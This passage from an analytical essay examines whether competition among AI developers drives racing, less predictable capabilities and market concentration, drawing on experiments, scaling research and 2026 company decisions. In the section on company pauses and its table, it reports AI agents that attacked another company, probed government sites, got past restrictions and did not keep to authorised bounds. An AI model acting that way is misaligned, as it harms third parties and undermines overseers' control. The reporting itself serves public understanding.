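Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which higher-earning strategies spread. When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, always choosing Unsafe does best. At 60 per cent, the best strategy is to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 per cent it is to open with Safe and then copy the rival. Real participants behaved almost the same way at 60 per cent as at 90 per cent, and the simulation fits their behaviour best when the researchers add a lot of random behaviour to it.

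The experiment's most important limitation on the question of rivalry is that every participant had a rival. The researchers varied the risk but not the competition, so the experiment cannot show how often the same people would have chosen Unsafe without a rival. Some presumably would have, because Unsafe paid more.

### From volunteers to companies

A careful player in this experiment was safe whatever the rival did. In the race models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one developer's catastrophe ruins all of them, so caution gives only partial protection. That should make companies less careful than the volunteers. But a volunteer endangered only their own bonus, while a company that endangers the public has to consider regulators, courts and its own staff. The experiment cannot show which of these differences matters more.

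The volunteers also had far better information than developers do. The screen showed them their exact risk and every move their rival had made. Developers disagree about the size of the danger and rarely see how carefully a rival tests its models. Copying is therefore most plausible when the rival's move is public, such as a launch or a change of policy. At most, the experiment suggests that people become somewhat reckless themselves when they see a rival being reckless, even when they could lose everything they have won.

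### What the companies did

Anthropic has written its rivals' progress into its own safety rules, which developers seldom do. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is much like how the leader behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where it takes only as much care as its lead allows.

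In an earlier case, Elon Musk signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of powerful new models. According to Gizmodo, he publicly launched a company to compete with the existing developers a few months later. Like the companies in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, he may have preferred a general pause but seen no point in staying out once nobody paused. He may also have wanted time to catch up.

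Since August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have also slowed down without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic then became the second leading developer to reveal a pause, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported the next pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists OpenAI's decision to halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra among the year's incidents.

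| Date (2026) | Developer | What it did | Background | Rivals' launches in the same weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic | Loosened: dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Would not pause without a significant lead | – |
| August | OpenAI | Slowed: paused some post-training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August | Its agents had attacked another company during a test | xAI's Grok 4.6, 12 August |
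| August | Anthropic | Slowed: paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July | xAI's Grok 4.6, 12 August |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Slowed: paused training of its latest models | Its agents had got past restrictions | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Slowed: shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September |
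| 30 November | Anthropic | Slowed: announced that it had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January | No incident, according to the company | – |

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.6 in August (9to5Mac, 2026, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6, claiming GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5-level intelligence*). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*), and Google launched Gemini 4 Argon (9to5Google, 2026, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*). These companies had probably been preparing their models for months, so the dates do not show that they sped up to take advantage of a competitor's pause. But they did not hold back their releases to match it either.

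A pause in training is also a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because the developer can keep selling the models it has already trained. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it ended the hold on its largest run. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice, because OpenAI had planned to release it to the public in October.

All but the last of these slowdowns followed trouble with the developer's own systems. They are evidence against the view that a company in a race never slows down alone, but they don't show much willingness to slow down for other people's safety. A developer whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has its own reasons to stop, including lawsuits, investigations and the risk that it will happen again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a company slows down whatever its rival does if the danger to its own future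 profits is great enough.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic's delay of pretraining is the best test in this record because no accident forced it. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he wanted time mainly to secure the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

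Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had also already reassigned dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from teams that train and run models, and was moving more than 100 others. The company is trying out a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using it in research on its successors.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, with three equal developers, arriving six weeks late would reduce a developer's chance of winning by a little over 2 percentage points and its expected payoff by just under 4 per cent. Those figures depend on assumed inputs, but they suggest that a racing company could accept such a delay if it expected a moderate gain in safety.

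Postponing one large training run may set a company back even less than this, because it can keep improving its existing models and methods in the meantime, and the later run may be better as a result. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, progress that took six weeks last year would take three.

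Part of the work also protects Anthropic's own business. A competitor that stole the model weights would get for free what Anthropic paid to train, so a company that cared only about its lead would also want to secure them. Improving alignment is better evidence of restraint, though customers value that too.

The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. Before it went public, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might value the shares less because the company has a legal duty to consider the public benefit. One day's trading proves little, since the shares had been on the market for less than two weeks and investors may have been reacting to something else. But the rise counts against the idea that shareholders will immediately abandon a developer that slows down.

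### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, is the most detailed account of how a developer sees the trade-off. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic warns in the filing that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less restrained rivals. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it also warns that the rest of the industry may not adopt such measures, which would leave risks that Anthropic cannot remove alone.

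Anthropic also warns investors that a serious accident involving any frontier system could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models did no harm. This risk resembles the hazard externality in Gan's model. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company also says its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place.

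In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic will not pace development on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators in. He also concludes that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right about the second point, Anthropic is telling investors that competition gives it a reason to speed up the process that Amodei says companies should limit. The November delay came a month later and partly contradicts the first point, although it lasted only six weeks.

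A prospectus is useful evidence because a company can be sued for misleading investors, but that threat also encourages it to list every conceivable risk. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's list is still unusually long, at 93 pages compared with SpaceX's 38. A warning that safety might slow the company down does not show how often safety has done so, and the warning also presents the company as more responsible than its competitors.

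The voting rules are firmer evidence because they determine who can put pressure on management. Anthropic's co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally appoints a majority of the board. Outside shareholders who wanted faster development could complain or sell their shares, but they could not outvote the founders. If Anthropic races, the founders' judgement is therefore a more likely cause than a shareholder revolt.

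### Was rivalry the reason?

Nobody can observe how Anthropic would act without rivals, but Amodei has come close to saying that it would move more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators unilaterally, but proposed limiting the rate of progress through coordination. Someone who thinks the industry is moving too fast but wants others to slow down too is describing racing as defined in the models.

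His position is not new for Anthropic, which wrote in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to an analysis by Fudan University, the pause Anthropic had in mind depended on well-resourced developers in several countries stopping under the same conditions, with verification. OpenAI argued that same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

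A company risks little by making such a statement, because if it promises to stop only if everyone else does, it may never have to. The statements can also be good publicity. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft filing for the share sale on 1 June, three days before it published its post about slowing down. The sale gives the company another motive for looking responsible, though that doesn't make the post insincere. Such statements would be better evidence of a company's intentions if there were a proposed common rule that it had to support or oppose.

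Customer demand is another reason to move fast. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Many of the customers using those models had probably just moved from an older Claude model, as a monopolist's customers would, so the figure doesn't prove that a developer must keep launching or lose its customers. Price cuts are a clearer sign of rivalry. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 per cent in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July.

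Large debts and contracts also make a company need revenue quickly, even if no competitor is near. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* puts the figure at $475 billion, most of it noncancelable. But Anthropic presumably signed such large contracts partly to keep up with its competitors, so removing this pressure from the calculation would also remove some of the effect of rivalry.

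Amodei's belief in the benefits of AI would give him a reason to hurry even without competitors. He trained as a biologist, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A founder with these views might develop AI quickly even if every American competitor closed, because he would still want to cure diseases and build AI before a foreign state does.

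Rivalry may even explain some of the caution. Amodei says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best when Anthropic leads, which also speeds up the field. The mechanism is plausible because researchers are scarce and many care about safety, but the evidence is one employer's account of its own recruiting. A practice that attracts staff also may not prevent a disaster.

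One way to separate these motives is to find a time when pressure from a competitor changed for reasons unrelated to the company under study. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a candidate. If fear of OpenAI had been driving Anthropic, Anthropic should have felt freer to slow down after 28 September, and two months later it announced that it had. But Google had launched a new model in the meantime, and Anthropic had had its own incidents over the summer. Anthropic's internal schedules could help settle the question, because if its managers were already planning the delay in August, OpenAI's decision in September cannot have prompted it.

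Comparing developers could also help distinguish the motives. If competition is the cause, a company's pace should change with the gap between it and its competitors. If investors are the cause, its pace should follow fundraising and share sales more closely than competitors' launches. If a founder's beliefs are the cause, its pace should be steady and little affected by investors or competitors. This would require data on many decisions from each company, including those it never announced.

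Outsiders cannot make these comparisons yet because they cannot see most of the decisions. A launch is public, but a pretraining run that starts in January looks the same whether the company postponed it or had always planned that date. Delays also happen for ordinary reasons. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* recounts that in 2024 Amodei stopped giving a date for Claude Opus 3.5, which Anthropic had meant to release that year. The same article describes reports that OpenAI and Google were struggling with disappointing models at the time. A developer with a technical problem could present the resulting delay as caution. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so in November, but outsiders could not have known if it had.

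The evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit could confirm when the run started and, from planning documents, when the company had meant to start it. They would find Anthropic's motives harder to establish, unless managers had written down their reasons before they knew how competitors and investors would react.

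## Whether competition makes capabilities less predictable

Developers that hurry do not necessarily build systems with less predictable capabilities. To show that they do, researchers would need forecasts of capabilities, a measure of the forecasts' error, and a comparison between developers under more and less competitive pressure. They have made progress on forecasting and measurement, mostly with small models, but much less on the comparison.

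### How to score a forecast

A forecast of an AI system's abilities should specify the ability, the test that will measure it, and the date or the amount of training compute. Who makes the forecast also matters, because the hypothesis about rivalry concerns what surprises developers, but most published forecasts come from outsiders.

According to *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a model's score also depends on the version of the test, the prompts and tools, the computing power allowed for each answer, and the method of marking. METR, for example, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both an old and a new version of its tests. If one model's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on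 the new one, although with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6. Someone who joined the two series without adjusting them would see progress speed up partly because the tests had changed.

Scoring a forecaster takes many forecasts, because a single miss may be bad luck. If the forecaster gives 90 per cent ranges, about nine in ten should contain the result, and the ranges should be narrow enough to be useful. Forecasts that are always too low by a similar amount do less harm than scattered ones, because anyone who notices the pattern can correct for it. For predictions that an ability is about to appear, Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, also asks how much warning they give and how often they raise a false alarm about a model that never acquires the ability.

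### Why smooth progress can look sudden

Scaling laws describe a smooth fall in a model's average error at predicting text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most common form, which in simpler letters is:

average error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain no matter how large N and D became. Researchers fit E and the other constants to the results of smaller models. If a were 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters would halve the second term.

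Even these laws have misled developers. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, so developers trained early large models on too little data for their size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

A smooth fall in average error can produce a sudden gain on a long task. If a task fails when any step goes wrong, and mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of completing it is the accuracy per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

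| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A modest improvement, from 95 to 99 per cent success on each step, takes a model from failing nearly all 50-step tasks to finishing most of them. Small forecasting errors grow in the same way. A developer that expects 98 per cent success per step and gets 99 is off by one point on each step and by about 24 points on the whole task. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which raises their success rate on long tasks and makes that rate harder to calculate.

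### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that seemed to appear only in larger models. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they had 13 billion parameters. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be to blame. Google later got above chance just by training a larger model of the same general type. This result surprised even GPT-3's developers, although they had offered their explanation only as a possibility.

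Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that abilities usually seem to emerge suddenly because of how the tests are scored. They found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, which produces the same effect as the 50-step task. The other gives full credit only if the model rates the right option above the others. If there are two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 40 to 60 per cent, its score goes from zero to full marks. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the model's probability and the truth, its error would fall from 0.36 to 0.16.

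When Schaeffer and his co-authors marked GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the sudden improvement became gradual. Adding more test questions also revealed gradual improvement, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts looks incapable on a test of a hundred questions. They also chose a marking scheme that made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported sudden emergence.

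Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this argument. They acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains, and showed that average error on six of their tasks fell while the scores stayed near chance. But they said this did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

That objection still matters for judging rivalry. A developer who chooses a gradual measure before training will see fewer jumps. But a customer who wants a working program, or a criminal who wants a working cyberattack, needs the whole task done. A model can quickly become able to do the whole task even if nothing sudden happened inside it. A forecast of the gradual measure helps only if someone knows how to convert it into success on the task.

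### Abilities that appear by chance

Training begins from random parameter values, and the order of the data is usually random too. A number called the seed determines these random choices, and researchers can repeat a run with a different one. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used hundreds of seeds to train small models on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models formed two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that mostly failed. The proportion that succeeded grew gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump if one model happened to fail and the next happened to succeed.

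The two groups remained when the researchers used a gradual measure of error, so the scoring method cannot explain every jump. Zhao and colleagues also found two groups in a language model with half a billion parameters. They randomised part of its upper layers 80 times and trained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, some copies learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others did not. A model three times the size learned the format consistently.

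Chance also affects when an ability appears. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size trained from different random seeds. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, but at different points in training. The ability appeared when parts of the network learned which earlier words to use. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before that point, it recovered most of the ability.

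A frontier developer cannot afford to train its largest model hundreds of times. If an ability depends on chance at that size, the developer can at best forecast its probability. The effect may be limited to a range of sizes, since larger models in both studies succeeded more reliably. Nobody has run this experiment on a frontier model. A monopolist would face the same randomness, so these results favour the view that unpredictability comes from the technology rather than from competition.

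### Early warnings in small models

Howe looked inside language models for signs that they were about to acquire an ability. He trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed, and studied when they learned to continue repeated sequences. Before a model could do this, part of its network had to learn to look at the previous word. The timing of that step almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired the ability, and the step typically came 975 training steps earlier, about 15 per cent of the run. A rule based on average error ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

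Howe then fixed the rule and tried it on two new set-ups. His predicted ranges contained the result for 10 out of 10 models in one and 9 out of 10 in the other. The rule failed on a language he invented, in which looking at the previous word was useful for other reasons. It wrongly predicted the ability for all ten models that could not acquire it, and he had to combine it with a second sign to remove these false alarms.

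These results come from one researcher's preprint and concern an ability whose precursor was already known. A developer cannot watch for the precursor of an ability that nobody has thought of. Even for a familiar ability, it would have to examine the model during training and be willing to stop the run. A close rival might make it less willing to stop.

### Forecasts from compute

Other researchers predict scores without looking inside the model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of mostly open-weight models to estimate the best score developers could realistically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They drew a curve that 98 per cent of models should fall below, then checked it against models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the proportion below the curve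 was within two percentage points of the 98 per cent target.

This result is weaker than it first appears. If 96 per cent of new models fall below the curve, 4 per cent exceed it, which is twice the share the researchers intended. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that did not account for compute. The researchers also checked the curves only at amounts of compute that earlier models had used, so the main test does not show whether the curves could forecast the performance of a model larger than any before it.

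Newer models kept scoring above the curve on hard mathematics problems. Models that had only been pre-trained scored far below the achievable level in mathematics, but close to it on a test of professional knowledge. Mathematical ability therefore depends heavily on the methods developers use after pre-training, and a forecast based on pre-training compute alone misses improvements in those methods.

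Forecasts also get worse when they extrapolate across a larger gap in compute. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used smaller training runs to predict how often a model from a larger run would solve school mathematics problems. Their predictions based on compute were reliable only if the largest of the smaller runs had used at least about a hundredth of the larger run's compute.

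Better measures can make capability forecasts more accurate. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predicted each step of expert solutions. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the next step in its solution. This method forecast accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of existing methods. Average error on ordinary web text was a poor guide to which of 18 models reasoned best.

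Developers can therefore use small models to forecast familiar abilities reasonably well if the next model is not too much larger and the training method stays similar. But Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably, so a developer that checks only the benchmarks that scale most predictably would overestimate how well it can forecast.

### The record at the frontier

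Measures that combine many tests have risen steadily. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines benchmark results into a single capabilities index, on which GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-5 gives about 166 for September 2026, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the model released that month at 167. This calculation uses some hindsight, because Epoch estimated the rate from data up to December 2025. The rate had also nearly doubled after April 2024, so extending the older trend from that point would have predicted only about half the progress that followed.

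Scores on individual tests have changed much less evenly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent in a set-up that used OpenAI's own method for managing the model's working memory. A forecaster who correctly predicted Astra's score in one set-up would have been wrong by about 37 points in the other.

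The jump shows that outsiders can learn little from a score near zero. It doesn't show that developers were surprised, because outsiders don't know what OpenAI or Anthropic expected internally. The index is steadier partly because it combines many tests, so a jump on one has a limited effect.

Experts have also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Earlier forecasts of scores on the MATH benchmark were too low as well. Experts could correct a steady bias of this kind, but they would have to recognise when it had ended.

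### How rivalry could make surprises more likely

Competition might lead a developer to take larger steps between tests. A company that is behind could skip an intermediate model and use all its chips for one training run, too large for forecasts from smaller models to work. But competing developers also benefit from releasing models often, which usually means smaller steps. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a hundredfold increase takes more than three years, and developers release many models in that time. The risk of too large a step is greatest for a newcomer that has a large data centre and no earlier models of its own, though it can train small models first.

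Those small trials can mislead a team that rushes them. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. They could not find a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, and they needed 256 to find an accurate one. But their smallest models took less than an hour to train on one chip, so a frontier developer would gain very little by skipping that work. Competition is therefore unlikely to make this part of forecasting worse, except where a method needs large and expensive trials.

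Competition can also lead to surprises more directly, by leaving developers less time for testing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI expressed concern in its Charter about a late-stage race "without time for adequate safety precautions". Grey and Segerie claim that developers often cut planned evaluations short after rivals announce breakthroughs, but they do not measure how often this happens or how much testing is lost.

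The lost testing time matters most for behaviour that is uncommon but not extremely rare. Suppose that a harmful behaviour occurs in one out of 10,000 uses, and that testers make 10,000 independent attempts a week. They have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in three weeks, but a 63 per cent chance in one week. If the behaviour occurs in one out of a million uses, the chances are only 3 per cent and 1 per cent, so users will probably find it first either way. A longer test does not help at all if the testers never try the right kind of input.

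Shorter testing also does not always lose information. Zhang and colleagues estimated nearly the same curves at about a fifth of the full evaluation cost by carefully choosing which models to test. A developer that found a similar saving might finish sooner and know just as much.

Competition could also push developers towards training methods that are less well understood. When several companies have similar amounts of compute, a new method is one of the few ways to get ahead. The rising scores in mathematics suggest that new methods can make old forecasts too low, and Howe found that they can also disable warning systems. In his experiments with small networks, the monitor that best avoided false alarms gave long warnings under ordinary training, but no longer did so when he changed the training method. The change disrupted the signals the monitor used to avoid false alarms, so a developer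 that adopts a new method may lose its warnings when it most needs them.

A monopolist would want better methods too, if only to save money. But competition plausibly changes how long a developer studies a method before using it on its largest model. This effect should be strongest for the first company to try the method, because the others can learn from its results. If AI systems do more of the research, developers may find it harder to understand their own methods whether or not they have rivals.

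Secrecy mainly affects what outsiders can predict. Costa examined 62 selected models and found no public estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed 2026 model in the sample. All 35 open-weight models had an estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Only seven models had both figures, which is too few to show reliably how the time horizon depends on compute.

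Competition gives developers a good reason for such secrecy. In Gan's model, developers that immediately publish all their findings about capabilities work from the same frontier, and none can gain a lead by speeding up. Security and fear of lawsuits could also explain some of the secrecy, and the makers of open-weight models compete while revealing much more. Secrecy makes a developer's own model more surprising to its staff only by depriving them of rivals' results. The public is worse off, since the most capable model may be one that a company has used internally for months.

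### How rivalry could make forecasts better

Competition for customers can reward reliability as well as some kinds of safety. In the 50-step example, a business gets little from a model that is 95 per cent accurate per step and a great deal from one that is 99 per cent accurate.

However, a model that is reliable in ordinary use can still have unpredictable abilities. Work that raises its accuracy per step from 95 to 99 per cent for an accountant may do the same for someone attacking a bank's computers. The model becomes steadier at tasks that customers have tried, but long tasks that nobody has tested also suddenly become possible. Customers reward developers for finding failures in the product, and much less for looking for abilities they did not ask for.

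Rivals' models also help a developer predict what its own will be able to do. If a competitor's model with similar compute can already solve a type of problem, the developer should expect its own next model to solve it. Zhang and colleagues could draw their curves only because many organisations had released models, since one company's models would have given them far fewer points. Patel and colleagues used expert solutions from open-weight models made by three competitors, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba. A developer could use a rival's answers in the same way to forecast its own model's capabilities.

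This benefit depends on what rivals reveal, and it is smallest for the leading company, which has nobody ahead to learn from. It is also limited to abilities that somebody has tested. Still, the followers in a close race with many public models may be better informed than a monopolist. A monopolist could partly compensate by training more trial models, but it would choose them all itself and might repeat the same mistake.

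### The best of several developers

The number of developers also affects how predictable the field's best result is, even if no developer changes its behaviour. Suppose each developer's next model gets a score drawn from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. With one developer, the best score therefore has the same average and spread. With three independent developers, the best score averages 0.85 and has a standard deviation of only 0.75. The field advances faster, but its best result is easier to forecast, because it is unlikely that all three developers do badly or that any one of them does extremely well.

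A forecaster who overlooks the number of developers will still do poorly. The best of three results exceeds a single developer's average seven times out of eight, so someone who uses a typical company's expected result as the forecast for the whole field will usually guess too low. This could explain some of the experts' underestimates, though nobody has shown that they reason this way.

The reduction in spread depends on the shape of the distribution and on the developers' independence.

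| How each developer's result varies | One developer: average | One developer: spread | Best of three: average | Best of three: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Normal, with half the variance shared | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Exponential, independent | 1 | 1 | 1.83 | 1.17 |
| A 2% chance of a breakthrough worth 10, otherwise 0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.59 | 2.35 |

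If developers use similar methods and data, their results rise and fall together, and a second or third developer adds less to both speed and predictability. If results follow an exponential distribution instead of a normal one, very good results are more likely, and having three developers increases the spread.

The last row resembles the experiments with random seeds, in which a model either learns an ability or does not. If three developers each have a 2 per cent chance of a breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 6 per cent, so a breakthrough is still unlikely but harder to rule out. If each has a 50 per cent chance, at least one succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time, which is easier to predict than a coin toss. More developers therefore make common abilities easier to forecast and rare ones harder, and the rare ones are probably a greater worry for safety.

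This calculation applies to the field as a whole, not to any one company. Each of the three developers knows as little about its own next model as it did before, but with more models, there are more chances that one will surprise its developer.

### Whether anyone has isolated the effect

None of these forecasting studies tests the effect of competition. The researchers changed seeds, data, model size or training settings, and compared models without considering how close each developer's rivals were. Grey and Segerie's claim about shortened evaluations is a reasonable inference from commercial incentives, but they support their wider argument with the spread of addictive recommendation algorithms, which is a different kind of harm. Isolating the effect of competition would require data that developers rarely publish.

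A suitable study would ask developers to record their expected scores, with ranges, before each large training run. An outside evaluator would keep the forecasts sealed and compare them with the results. The evaluator could check whether forecasts were less accurate when a rival was close, after allowing for how much larger the new model was and how new the training method was. The evaluator would also have to score the width of the ranges, because companies might set wide ones to avoid embarrassment.

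Even then, five developers with three or four large models each would produce only 15 to 20 comparisons a year. Costa estimates that it would take 23 to 31 models to detect a 10 per cent distortion between two versions of a single test, and the effect of rivalry would be harder to isolate because companies differ in many other ways. It would be quicker to record how many days of testing each developer planned and how many it completed, along with the dates of rivals' launches. Those figures could show whether rivalry shortens testing, and the evaluator could then check whether users found more unexpected behaviour in the models that had lost the most testing time.

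## Whether competition is concentrating power

The evidence on concentration is better than the evidence on unpredictable capabilities, because publicly traded companies have to publish accounts, while companies rarely publish what they expected a model to do. It is still hard to interpret, because a company can dominate one market and have little presence in another, and because the lead can keep changing among the same few companies.

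### How to measure concentration

Calculating the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, starts with choosing a market, meaning a set of products that customers treat as substitutes. A student looking for a chatbot can choose almost any developer's product, but a hospital that has to run the model on its own servers may be limited to open-weight models. The HHI is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. Shares of 40, 35, 15 and 10 per cent give 1,600 + 1,225 + 225 + 100 = 3,150, while five equal companies give 2,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same figure, about 3.2 with the first set of shares.

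Under the 2023 US Merger Guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800, so even a market split equally among five companies exceeds the threshold. Regulators use the guidelines to judge mergers, so they also look at how much a merger would raise the HHI. If the two smallest companies in the first market merged, the HHI would rise by 2 × 15 × 10, or 300, to 3,450.

With AI models, both steps are difficult. In *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, Thomas (2026) considers revenue, web traffic, downloads and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads or writes), and finds it hard to get comparable data that cover the whole market. He argues that where shares are unavailable, regulators have to look directly at how companies compete. *The ATOM Report* (2026) also describes the adoption of open-weight models as opaque. Downloading a model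 involves no payment, and whoever downloads it might delete it the next day or use it to serve a million customers.

### One industry, several answers

Revenue is probably the best single measure. Anthropic's was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. US rules require an auditor to check annual figures like these before a company sells shares, but quarterly figures are usually unaudited. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) writes that Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* cites a person familiar with its accounts who said its revenue had nearly tripled in a year.

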